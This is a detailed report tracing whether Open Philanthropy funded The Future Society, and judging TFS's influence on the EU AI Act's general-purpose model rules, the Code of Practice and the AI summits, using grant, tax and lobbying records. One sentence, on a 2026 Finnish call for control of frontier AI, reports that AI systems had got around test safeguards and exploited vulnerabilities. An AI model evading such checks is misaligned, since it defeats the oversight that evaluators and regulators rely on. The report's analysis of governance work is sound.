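# Open Philanthropy and The Future Society: the funding record and the AI policy work

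## The funder, the organisation and the policy processes

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that changed its name in November 2025, has funded work on the risks of artificial intelligence since 2015. The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit, registered in the United States and active in Europe, that advises governments on AI policy. The public record shows no grant from Open Philanthropy to TFS, and TFS named other donors in its 2023 entry in the EU's register of lobbyists. It is harder to establish what TFS did with its money and whether any of that work changed a law or an international agreement. Doing so requires some knowledge of both organisations, the EU's AI Act and the series of AI summits that began in 2023.

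### Open Philanthropy and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The couple's fortune has paid for most of its grants. When Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it said it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

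For most of its history the organisation worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, as Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) puts it. Its staff looked for recipients and recommended grants, and Good Ventures usually paid. Other donors have since taken a larger part, giving over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than double that in 2025 before the year ended. Coefficient Giving tells applicants in AI governance that successful proposals may be funded by Good Ventures or by any of more than 20 other philanthropists. A grant that the organisation recommended could therefore be recorded under another funder's name.

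The organisation has also changed how it publishes grants. The founders chose "Open" in 2014 partly to signal unusual transparency, and in the early years staff published notes of nearly every conversation with experts. They stopped as the organisation grew. Until the renaming, a central database listed grants across all programmes. Now each programme is a fund that outside donors can join, with its own page and "featured" grants. The word "featured" suggests that these pages list only some grants, so absence from the current website is weaker evidence that a recipient got no grant than absence from the old database was.

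### The Future Society

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded TFS in 2014. He first ran it as an incubated group at the Harvard Kennedy School of Government, according to the OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe*. TFS became a US nonprofit in 2016. InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*, a profile on a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists tax filings from 2016 on and dates the tax exemption to May 2017.

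TFS's early work was wide-ranging. It ran a seven-month online civic debate on how to govern AI and released the results at the European Parliament in September 2018. It facilitated a roundtable on AI governance in Dubai, and in 2021 it worked with the French bank Société Générale and 16 of its African branches on the responsible use of AI. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* lists all of these among its many past projects, along with work on contact tracing and on AI in the response to COVID-19.

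TFS's work went deeper in two areas, national strategy and the courts. In 2020–2021, Rwanda's government engaged TFS to help write its AI strategy, in a project run by the German development agency GIZ, as the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) recorded at the time. The assignment covered a national policy, ethical guidelines and a plan for putting them into practice. TFS did similar work for Ghana and Tunisia in 2022. For the courts, TFS and UNESCO developed a six-module online course that introduces judges and other court staff to AI. IAU's *Unesco MOOC Artificial Intelligence and The Rule of Law* describes the course's subject as the risks and opportunities of AI in justice systems, including those for human rights. TFS also wrote a model protocol for the software that lawyers use to sort documents before a trial, and in 2019 it co-founded an annual conference, the Athens Roundtable.

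The tax figures that InfluenceWatch reproduces suggest that TFS at first relied largely on fees. In 2019 it took in about $469,000, two-thirds of it "program service revenue", the tax form's term for what a nonprofit earns from its work. In 2020 revenue doubled to about $951,000, and gifts and grants supplied 94 per cent of it. In 2021 they supplied 84 per cent of $755,000. An organisation funded by grants has more room to choose its subject than one that must work on what its clients need, though it also has donors to satisfy.

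TFS narrowed its work around 2023. It called 2022 a year of transition, and by autumn 2023 InfluenceWatch was describing a new focus on the risks of developing advanced AI systems and renewed attention to US federal and state policy. This was a change of emphasis, because TFS had advised EU policymakers on the safety and trustworthiness of AI since 2018. But it brought TFS much closer to the concerns for which Open Philanthropy funds AI work, so a search for a grant should concentrate on the years from 2023 on.

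Miailhe remained chief executive until December 2023, according to the biography *Nicolas Miailhe*, and went on to lead PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that tests AI models. His successor, Nicolas Moës, is an economist who had followed EU legislation on AI and worked on the drafting of the AI Act. SCAI's *Nicolas Moes* (2025), a speaker profile from a Singapore AI conference, also lists him as a member of the international and European committees that write technical standards for AI. Laws such as the AI Act leave much of their detail to standards.

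The Future Society's *Press Room* lists TFS's three current programmes as International AI Governance, European AI Governance and AI Security Policy. The international programme pursues "red lines", meaning agreed limits on what AI systems may do or what people may do with them. It also promotes shared systems for reporting AI incidents across borders and helps governments outside the United States and China write rules for powerful models. The 2026 European publications in The Future Society's *Research and Insights* include a memo on what "state of the art" risk management should mean under the AI Act and a report on Europe's dependence on foreign AI. Little of TFS's current work concerns the courts and national strategies it worked on earlier.

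### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour, and set strict requirements for others, such as hiring or policing. A model that can write, translate, program and answer medical questions is hard to classify this way because it has no single use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the treatment of these general-purpose AI models became one of the most contested parts of the law.

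EU laws of this kind take their final shape in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. In *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), The Future Society urged governments and Parliament to give the agreement the formal approval it still needed, arguing that a new law would take at least two more years. The Act entered into force in August 2024. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) interpreted it as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, and doubted whether regulators could enforce it and whether it would remain suitable over time.

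The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Nearly every provider must document its models and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce the dangers, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A model initially falls into this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the policy brief *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) and Lisa Soder of the Berlin think tank Interface estimated that about 33 models would pass this threshold, whereas the people drafting the detailed rules had wanted to cover only 5 to 15 providers. Companies that breach the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

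The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is responsible for supervision. The Commission's *European AI Office* describes it as the foundation of a single system of AI governance. One of the office's first large tasks was to organise the writing of the Code of Practice, which turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is limited to models with systemic risk. A company may ignore the Code and show in some other way that it obeys the law, but Prović expects companies that do this to face closer scrutiny.

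Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code over eleven months and took comments on successive drafts from companies, academics, governments and civil society. Prović, an AI Office official, counts over 1,000 participants, while the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the figure as nearly 1,000. The final version came out in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board of member states' representatives approved it just before the rules took effect, as Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reported.

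### The summits

The summits have no such legal force. Governments, companies and invited experts meet and issue a declaration, make voluntary promises or commission further work. The British government held the first summit, on the dangers of the most advanced models, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It led to the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, in which a large group of experts surveyed the evidence. At the follow-up in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed commitments to set out how they would test their models and manage severe risks.

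France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda. TFS took part in the official consultation before the summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. India followed with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027 (SWI swissinfo.ch, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026), with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as co-host (ANI, *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026).

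Governments also acted outside this series in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warned that AI systems had recently got around the safeguards of tests and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it at the start. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they asked for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Thirty countries had backed the call by 6 November, when TFS published five recommendations in reply. Three days later the French presidency issued a further text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the Dutch government published the next day as a "declaration" (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, Government.nl, 2026). This text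 is separate from the outcome of the 2025 Paris summit, with which it is easily confused.

### Four levels of influence

An organisation that works on a law or a summit can show influence at four levels: the work it produced, its access to officials, a match between its advice and the adopted text, and counterfactual influence (the difference between what was decided and what would have been decided without the organisation). Evidence of success at one level does not establish success at the next.

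The work an organisation produced is the easiest thing to check, using dated publications, event programmes or consultation results. TFS listed fifteen publications between 19 February and 6 November 2026, about one every two and a half weeks. The list is good evidence of effort, but it does not show whether any official read the publications.

Showing that an organisation has access to policymakers requires records of contact, such as meetings in a lobbying register, seats on expert groups, contracts or lists of invited speakers. Government records deserve more trust than an organisation's own newsletter, since advocates have good reason to advertise their contacts. TFS has clearer evidence of this kind than most advocacy groups, because Rwanda's technology ministry, MINICT, names it in *Artificial Intelligence Background* among those who supported the national AI policy.

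To show that advice influenced an adopted text, the advice must have come before the text, and the provision must be missing from the draft officials had before they received the advice. The wording should also be specific. Prović observes that the G7's principles, the Seoul commitments and the British and American guidance converge on much the same things, including risk management, model testing and cybersecurity. Because nearly everyone recommended testing, its appearance in the 2025 Code is very weak evidence that a group that recommended it in 2024 had any influence. An unusual definition or numerical threshold that appears in the law a few months after one organisation proposed it is far better evidence.

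A law can closely match an organisation's recommendations even if the organisation had little influence on it. To use invented figures, suppose that a provision had an 85 per cent chance of adoption without the organisation and a 90 per cent chance with it. The organisation could truthfully say that the law contains what it asked for, but its involvement raised the chance of adoption by only five percentage points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the usual evidence is testimony from the officials who drafted the text, internal drafts that change right after a submission, or proof that nobody else was asking for the same thing. Such proof is hard to find for the Code, which had about a thousand participants in its drafting. Rwanda's policy poses the same problem on a smaller scale. GIZ and a local technology centre also supported it, and a government that had already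 decided to have an AI strategy might have hired another adviser.

A funder also has to ask whether the organisation would have done the work anyway, with other money. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal estimates of what a single grant achieves are of limited use where the goal is to make some catastrophe less likely. In such fields its staff rely more on intermediate goals and on comparing grants qualitatively. For a policy group, those goals would probably include gaining access and having its wording adopted, which an outsider can at least partly check.

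## What grant and tax records show, and the funder's stated reasons

The closest link between Open Philanthropy's money and TFS is through another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF organises funding rounds in which independent assessors recommend donations to groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the 2026 round, SFF named Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, as sources of a grant to TFS. It listed $42,000, a further $150,000 that TFS receives only if it raises money elsewhere, and $277,000.

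SFF appears to list amounts in the same order as donors, which would mean the $277,000 came from Moskovitz. A 2023 grant to TFS supports this reading. SFF listed the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, before Tallinn, and listed $365,000 before $11,000. TFS separately declared 365,000 from FLI for that year.

This is still not a grant from Open Philanthropy, which by then had been renamed Coefficient Giving. SFF mentions neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures in the entry, and gives the purpose only as general support, so TFS may spend the money on any of its work. There is also little sign that Moskovitz singled TFS out. His name is on about 70 of the round's roughly 115 entries, including those for a mathematics conference and a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

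He may have joined late. SFF named Tallinn as the round's funder when it invited applications, and the main round then came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate.

SFF's method makes it hard to infer a donor's opinion of a grantee from the size of a grant. SFF said of an earlier round that each funder decides how much to defer to each assessor and can adjust the final amounts. The $277,000 therefore probably reflects the assessors' view of TFS as well as Moskovitz's trust in particular assessors.

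Moskovitz's grant cannot have paid for TFS's work on the AI Act, the Code of Practice or the New Delhi summit. SFF planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in the autumn, by which time the Act was law, the Code was a year old and the summit was over.

### The search for a direct grant

A typical published record of an Open Philanthropy grant, Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, gives the recipient, the month of the award (November 2024), the amount ($636,000), and a paragraph on the purpose that names Open Philanthropy as the adviser. Web searches turn up no such record for TFS from either funder. These searches are less reliable than searching the two funders' databases directly, because search engines index such sites only in part.

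Some grants never appear in a public database. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of funders posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, and its author did not know how much the non-public grants totaled. Grants that other philanthropists make on Coefficient Giving's advice are another gap.

Tax returns offer a partial check. American charities may leave donors' names out of the public copy of their yearly return, the Form 990, but private foundations must list the groups they fund. *Future Society Inc*, a page on the fundraising website Kindora, gathers these listings for TFS and shows six funders, not including Good Ventures.

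Kindora's list is clearly incomplete and could easily have missed another foundation. It omits the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which gave TFS $250,000 in 2022, according to InfluenceWatch. It shows a total of $155,000 from FLI, less than half of the single FLI grant that SFF lists for 2023. Kindora also gives an overall total of $4.5 million from five funders, but its six rows add up to about $2.2 million.

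### The donors TFS named for 2023

TFS's own declaration for 2023 is the best record of where its money came from in any one year. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes entries from the EU's register of lobbyists, has the one TFS filed for that year. TFS put its total budget at €1,990,992 and named five contributors:

| Contributor | Declared amount |
|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 |
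| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 |

The five amounts add up to €1,921,000, which leaves about €70,000 for everything else. But TFS stated that sponsorship of the Athens Roundtable brings in 10 to 12.5 per cent of its yearly revenue. On a budget of this size, that would be roughly €200,000 to €250,000, which is too much to fit within the remaining €70,000.

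A likely explanation is that TFS converted its budget into euros but left the contributions in dollars. The FLI figure matches SFF's $365,000 exactly. TFS's tax return shows total revenue of $2,173,381, according to ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit filings. Dividing that by the declared budget gives a rate of $1.09 to the euro, close to the market rate in 2023. If the five contributions were in dollars, the remainder is $252,381, or 11.6 per cent of revenue, which is within the range TFS gave for sponsorship.

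On this reading, there was little room in 2023 for a large grant from anyone else. The Tony Blair Institute's grant averaged $318,000 a year, more than the whole remainder. A smaller grant could still fit, since the remainder is not a firm limit. It depends on a guess about currencies and on TFS having named every major donor. Money from another source could also have come through one of the five.

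The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is the obvious candidate for such a route. It is a public charity that hosts donor-advised funds. A donor to one of these funds gives money to the charity, takes the tax deduction and later recommends grants. The charity pays the grants, and the recipient may record only the charity's name. The 377,000 in TFS's declaration could therefore have come from one donor or several, and the entry does not identify any.

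SFF is one possible source, because it keeps a donor-advised fund there under its own name, but it cannot easily account for the whole sum. Apart from the FLI money, which TFS declared separately, the SFF grants that TFS might have received in 2023 are $84,000 from the second round of 2022 and $11,000 from the second round of 2023. They total $95,000, about a quarter of the declared amount. SFF's two 2023 grants total $376,000, very close to the declared 377,000, but if TFS meant those grants, it counted FLI's money twice.

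The gap is larger in Kindora's figures, which show two grants totaling $1.8 million from the community foundation to TFS, so at least one was $900,000 or more. The grants to TFS that SFF lists from 2020 to 2025, excluding FLI's, total $725,000. Even allowing for Kindora's errors, another account holder has probably given TFS a substantial amount.

Open Philanthropy may be the donor behind the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's payments to TFS, but the evidence doesn't make this likely. Acknowledgements in some of the research Open Philanthropy supported credit the Open Philanthropy Project Fund, an advised fund of the foundation. But the foundation serves many wealthy donors in the technology industry, and no public record ties its payments to TFS to that fund.

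### How TFS grew

The tax returns show that TFS's income grew much faster than its spending. The table shows ProPublica's figures alongside the grants SFF lists for each year's rounds. TFS may have received some of these grants the following year.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end | SFF-listed grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $951,298 | $838,001 | $133,444 | $197,000 |
| 2021 | $755,388 | $725,188 | $156,416 | none |
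| 2022 | $2,090,712 | $1,075,832 | $1,171,296 | $84,000 |
| 2023 | $2,173,381 | $1,193,671 | $2,151,982 | $376,000 |
| 2024 | $3,406,697 | $1,927,009 | $3,630,507 | $97,000 |

The 2020 total consists of $130,000 from Tallinn, $30,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and $37,000 from SFF's own account. In 2025 TFS received a recommendation for $336,000, all from Tallinn. Twelve assessors, three of them anonymous, took part in that round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

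SFF has supported TFS steadily, but its grants did not drive the growth in contributions. Contributions nearly tripled in 2022, from $636,227 to $1,869,538. The McGovern Foundation's $250,000 and SFF's $84,000 account for less than a fifth of the 2022 total. The source of the remaining $1.5 million or so is missing from the funding record, the largest such gap up to 2023, and the gap falls just before TFS turned towards the risks of advanced AI. In 2024 contributions reached $3,263,719, of which SFF's grant made up 3 per cent.

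The Future Society's earlier donors had varied interests, and a single funder does not appear to have built the organisation. InfluenceWatch lists grants from the Mozilla Foundation and the Jain Family Institute and, for 2021, €101,592 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and €74,075 from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy.

Between 2022 and 2024, TFS spent only 55 per cent of what it took in. It ended 2024 with a comfortable reserve, as its net assets would have covered almost 23 months of spending at that year's rate. Accounting may explain part of this, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it.

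The reserve makes it especially hard to say what any one grant achieved. Suppose a donor gives $300,000 for general support, and TFS then publishes a memo on the AI Act that costs $50,000. TFS already had enough money to pay for the memo, so the grant may instead have added to the reserve, raised a salary or paid for an event two years later, though the donor might list the memo among the grant's results. Even a grant restricted to the memo could free $50,000 of TFS's other money for something else.

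An accountant could divide the cost of each output among the donors in proportion to what they gave. SFF's $336,000 from 2025 equals about 17 per cent of TFS's 2024 spending, so SFF would get 17 per cent of the credit for a year's work at that rate. This method shares out costs fairly, but it does not show what TFS would have done without SFF. Similarly, Moskovitz's $277,000 would fund about seven weeks of future work at the 2024 rate, but that does not show what TFS would do without the money.

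### Why Open Philanthropy funds AI governance

Open Philanthropy has published reasons for funding this kind of work, though not for funding TFS. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an early account, centers on "transformative AI", which it defines as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. A few systems with narrow abilities could meet this definition if their effects were large enough, even without a machine that matches humans at everything.

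Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it did not know which policy goals, if achieved, would make a good outcome more likely. A rule that slows a careless company might also help an even less careful rival, and a regulator set up too early might lock in the wrong standards. Open Philanthropy therefore funded research that might clarify the goals, efforts to build the field, and training and advice for governments and companies. TFS advises governments, so its work fits the last category, but so does the work of dozens of other groups.

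Open Philanthropy's later *Request for proposals* was more definite about the danger. It warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years, through deliberate misuse or through people losing control of systems that act on their own. It invited short applications in six subject areas, including for research projects, training programmes and general support. TFS could plausibly have applied after it changed focus in 2023, but there is no public evidence that it did.

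That call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving expected its AI governance funding to keep growing during the year, according to a copy of the notice on the grant-listing site Granted AI, but it moved staff time from the call to finding gaps itself. A new grant to a policy group would now be more likely to start with Coefficient Giving's staff than with an open application.

Open Philanthropy has also argued that AI policy groups need a variety of funders, and that European groups benefit from having European funders. An official in Brussels may discount advice from a group that depends on one American fortune. A group with one main donor would also struggle if that donor stopped giving.

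This argument is hard to apply to TFS, which works on European law but drew much of its declared 2023 income from American institutions. As a general view about how to fund the field, it could justify either a contribution from Coefficient Giving as one donor among several or leaving TFS to other donors, so it is not a reason for or against a grant to TFS.

### The European grants it did make

Open Philanthropy has been willing to fund similar work in Europe. Its *University of Michigan scalable oversight research* lists a recommended grant of $1,461,194 over two years to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, for general support. That averages about $730,000 a year, equal to 38 per cent of TFS's 2024 spending. A rule against European groups, or against unrestricted grants to them, therefore cannot explain why TFS has no published grant.

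Support from SFF did not rule the Simon Institute out either. The institute received $364,000 through SFF's rounds in 2024 and $400,000 in 2025, more than TFS received in either year.

The grant to the Tony Blair Institute was narrower, paying for AI governance papers, roundtables and policy briefings by Jakob Mökander and his team. An outsider can at least check whether this work was done, which is much harder with general support.

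Two other European grants went more towards training people than developing policy proposals. Open Philanthropy gave $1,493,840 to Talos Network, close to the size of the Simon Institute's grant, and $461,069 to Training for Good. Both organisations have run programmes that prepare people for careers in European AI policy. Training is a sensible investment for a funder that is unsure which policies to back, because trainees can change their minds as the evidence changes. It is also slow, and its effect on any particular law is even harder to trace than a think tank's.

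Funding people in this way has drawn the sharpest criticism of Open Philanthropy's policy network. In October 2023 Politico reported that the funder was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that the network steered lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and that this suited the leading AI companies. Part of the concern is that if one donor pays for many of the experts in a debate, officials may hear the same view from several of them and mistake it for independent agreement.

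Open Philanthropy partly answers concerns about dependence on one funder by agreeing that it is unhealthy and calling for more donors. More donors would spread the financial risk, but they wouldn't add much variety of opinion if they all took advice from the same staff.

The Politico report was about Washington, and its original criticism fits TFS poorly because Moskovitz's name first appears beside a TFS grant in 2026. A broader version of the criticism is stronger, since FLI and Tallinn share Open Philanthropy's concern about catastrophic risk and were both funding TFS by 2023, when it narrowed its work to advanced AI. Their donations may have encouraged that change or resulted from it. TFS also had its own reasons to change, since it already advised the EU on AI safety and ChatGPT had just made the subject a higher priority for policymakers.

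## What lobbying records and legal texts show about the EU work

TFS had a very small EU policy team. Its entry in the EU Transparency Register, which LobbyFacts copied in September 2024, lists four people: the executive director, the director for European AI governance, a senior associate and an analyst. One spent three-quarters of their time on this work, two spent half and one spent a quarter, which adds up to two full-time jobs. That total includes research and interviews as well as meetings with officials.

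### Proposals for general-purpose models

TFS published its main proposal for the AI Act, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, on 27 September 2023, about ten weeks before negotiators agreed on the law. TFS wanted the Act to treat general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them, and to set duties in three tiers. Cutting-edge models, made by about ten providers, would have to meet every requirement on TFS's list. Less capable models, made by about 14 providers (six of them also in the top tier), would have to meet only some. The 400 or more providers of generative AI systems would face the fewest requirements.

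TFS wanted to assign models to tiers by how general their abilities were, because it found that generality predicts risk quite well. It proposed using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in until someone developed a better measure. A company can predict this number before training starts, since compute makes up much of the cost.

Google argued against compute thresholds a few weeks later, in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It said that two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer checks its data and tests the result, and that better methods let small models do what once took large ones. Google preferred to sort models by their performance in tests, but it conceded that such tests were at an early stage. Lawmakers could use compute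 thresholds at once, though they were a cruder measure.

Later figures gave Google's objection some support. In December 2023, TFS counted at most three models above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold the Act adopted. Prović and Soder put the number at about 33 by 2025. As training budgets grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer at the cutting edge.

TFS's second paper, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), came out just before the final trilogue and estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's version, the strictest then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it budgeted €362,500 for five employees to run tests for three months, €101,162 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. The total was about €824,000, or 1.34 per cent of what TFS thought a company would invest in such a model. For a model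 a hundred times larger, the share fell to 0.07 per cent. TFS concluded that the EU could safely impose stricter binding duties than negotiators were considering, starting at 10²⁴ operations.

These percentages depend heavily on the estimate of total investment, which was about €61 million for the smaller model. More than two-thirds of that was staff costs, which TFS set at half of OpenAI's 2022 staff spending for models of every size. A start-up with a tenth of that payroll would invest about €23 million, and the same compliance bill would be 3.5 per cent of its investment. TFS also charged the full price of the chips to one model, although a company can reuse them, and it left out the cost of delaying a release.

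Other assumptions, such as paying all the testers San Francisco salaries, pushed the estimate up. The companies then training the largest models could probably still have afforded to comply. TFS called the cost "negligible", which is harder to defend for a small European developer.

### Meetings with the Commission

LobbyFacts lists seven high-level meetings between TFS and the European Commission, five of them about the AI Act. The first of these five took place on 6 October 2023, nine days after TFS published its tiered proposal. Two more followed on 23 and 30 November, while the rules for general-purpose models were still in dispute. The political agreement on the Act came on 8 December, according to the European Commission. The last two meetings, on 11 March and 27 June 2024, were about how to carry out the Act.

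The other two entries may describe a single meeting. They have the same date in August 2022, the same official and the same subject, strategic foresight. LobbyFacts warns that some meetings appear twice in its data.

TFS's recorded access was also narrow. Werner Stengg, who advised the commissioners in charge of digital policy, attended four of the five AI Act meetings. Maurits-Jan Prinz, from the office of the internal market commissioner Thierry Breton, attended the one on 23 November. Both were well placed because the Commission took part in the trilogue on the Act. But only the Parliament and the Council could adopt the Act, and LobbyFacts's list does not cover meetings with either.

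Each entry gives the date, place, subject and official, but not who asked for the meeting, what TFS proposed or how the official responded. The record would look the same whether the official wanted help with a draft or was merely being polite. The list covers only commissioners, their personal advisers and directors-general (the most senior civil servants). TFS may have had its most useful conversations with the less senior staff who work on the details of legal texts.

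The Future Society (TFS) reported in the register that it had published memos on the AI Office, and the subject of its March 2024 meeting included the office's "institutional set-up". The meeting is weak evidence that TFS shaped the office, because a structure had already been planned by January 2024. In a statement that month urging approval of the Act, TFS praised the plan for an office inside the Commission that could adapt policy as technology changed, with independent experts to develop ways of evaluating powerful models.

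But others had asked for such a body much earlier. In November 2022 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency*. The alliance, which represents small technology companies, supported the idea. The Future of Life Institute (2023), one of TFS's donors, included an AI Office in its recommendations for the trilogue. The Commission created the office in January 2024. TFS's March meeting came too late to affect whether the office would exist, though it could still have affected how the office was organised.

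### The tiers in the final law

TFS's proposal for tiered duties is its easiest recommendation to compare with the legal texts. The table shows it alongside the positions of the two lawmaking institutions and the duties in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

| Text or position | How it divided models | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | No tiers by capability; extra duties for generative AI | Reduce risks, involve independent experts, check training data, document the model, manage quality |
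| Council, during the negotiations | No binding tiers | Self-regulation under a code of conduct |
| TFS, September 2023 | Two tiers of models, separated by training compute, and a third tier for generative AI systems | The full list for cutting-edge models, fewer duties for the rest |
| Final Act, 2024 | Two tiers of models, with the upper one starting at 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training content for all; risk assessment and incident reports for the upper tier |

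The final Act is closer to TFS's proposal than to the Parliament's or the Council's position, but TFS probably did not originate the tiers. Google's paper from October 2023 treated them as an existing plan for reconciling the two institutions, and Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* attributes the tiered approach to the Commission. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the final rules to the substance of the Parliament's position, the structure of the Council's, proposals from the Commission and the Spanish presidency of the Council, and the EU's laws on online platforms. TFS may have discussed tiers with officials before September, but LobbyFacts lists no high-level meeting on the Act before October.

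The details match less well. TFS wanted stricter duties to start at 10²⁴ operations, but negotiators set the threshold at 10²⁵. TFS said the thresholds under discussion ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, so if negotiators had chosen its number, that would have been fairly good evidence of influence. In January 2024 TFS praised the summary of training content, but the Parliament's text had included one since June 2023, at least for copyrighted material.

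Google had also asked the Commission to draw up a code of practice with industry and experts for the most advanced models, and the Act provides for one. But Google wanted voluntary codes to settle most of the details, and the Act also includes binding duties and a compute threshold.

The trilogue was closed, so outsiders can compare the starting positions with the result but cannot follow the drafts in between. They cannot tell who first suggested 10²⁵, or whether that number was already in the text when TFS spoke to Stengg on 6 October. Negotiators also trade concessions, so a provision may survive because one side gave way on something unrelated. Even an official who remembered reading TFS's paper might not know whether it had mattered, since several organisations were making similar arguments.

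### The Code of Practice

TFS listed the Code's consultation and working groups among the EU files it was trying to influence. When the Code's third draft appeared in 2025, TFS published *Closing the Gap*, in which it asked for improvements in five areas of the rules for models with systemic risk. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the Code as an aid to companies until technical standards are ready.

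A match between TFS's five recommendations and the final Code would be hard to attribute to TFS, because other participants also say the Code reflects their advice. The European policy committee of the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, announced in *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code had incorporated several of its recommendations. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that joined all four working groups, said the Code had incorporated most of its recommendations.

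Both claims can be true even if neither organisation changed anything. If 20 groups asked for outside testing, and the drafters had decided to require it before reading any submissions, all 20 could truthfully report a success based on the same sentence.

People also disagree about whether the outcome was good. In 2023, Google argued that requiring outside testing regardless of whether a risk had been identified would be unworkable. It said that too few people were qualified to do the testing, and that testers who worked for several companies could learn all of their secrets. It also said that publishing the weaknesses testers found could help attackers. On this view, a group that won stricter testing rules would have burdened companies without making models much safer.

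Many civil society groups had the opposite complaint. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter on the Center for Democracy and Technology's website, objected that the third draft had moved several risks into an appendix of voluntary measures. These included threats to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The letter is weaker evidence about the final Code because it concerned a draft. But Flores Moleón (2026) examined the final version in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* and warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. He saw technology platforms becoming partners in regulation.

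Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) was more favourable. It predicted that the dispute would continue as many countries moved away from binding AI rules, but suggested that other governments could learn from the EU's approach.

### AI agents

Since 2025 TFS has turned to AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Most of the Act was written before such systems were in wide use. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on TFS's first report on the subject, Staes-Polet explained that two sets of rules can apply to the same agent. The company that makes the underlying model has duties under the chapter on general-purpose models. If someone uses the agent for a high-risk purpose such as hiring, the rules for high-risk systems apply as well.

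TFS wanted to divide the work according to what each company knows. The model's developer would map the broad ways an agent could cause harm, the company building the agent would examine specific scenarios, and the business using it would complete a simpler check. TFS put the greatest responsibility on model developers because they have the most money and technical knowledge.

A year later, two TFS employees and a legal scholar were more critical of the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argued that the Act assumes a fixed product with stable risks and a clear division of responsibility. An agent that keeps learning from new data and uses outside tools does not fit this description. The three also thought that the limits on agents could be weakened because companies have wide discretion and help write the standards, a concern close to Flores Moleón's.

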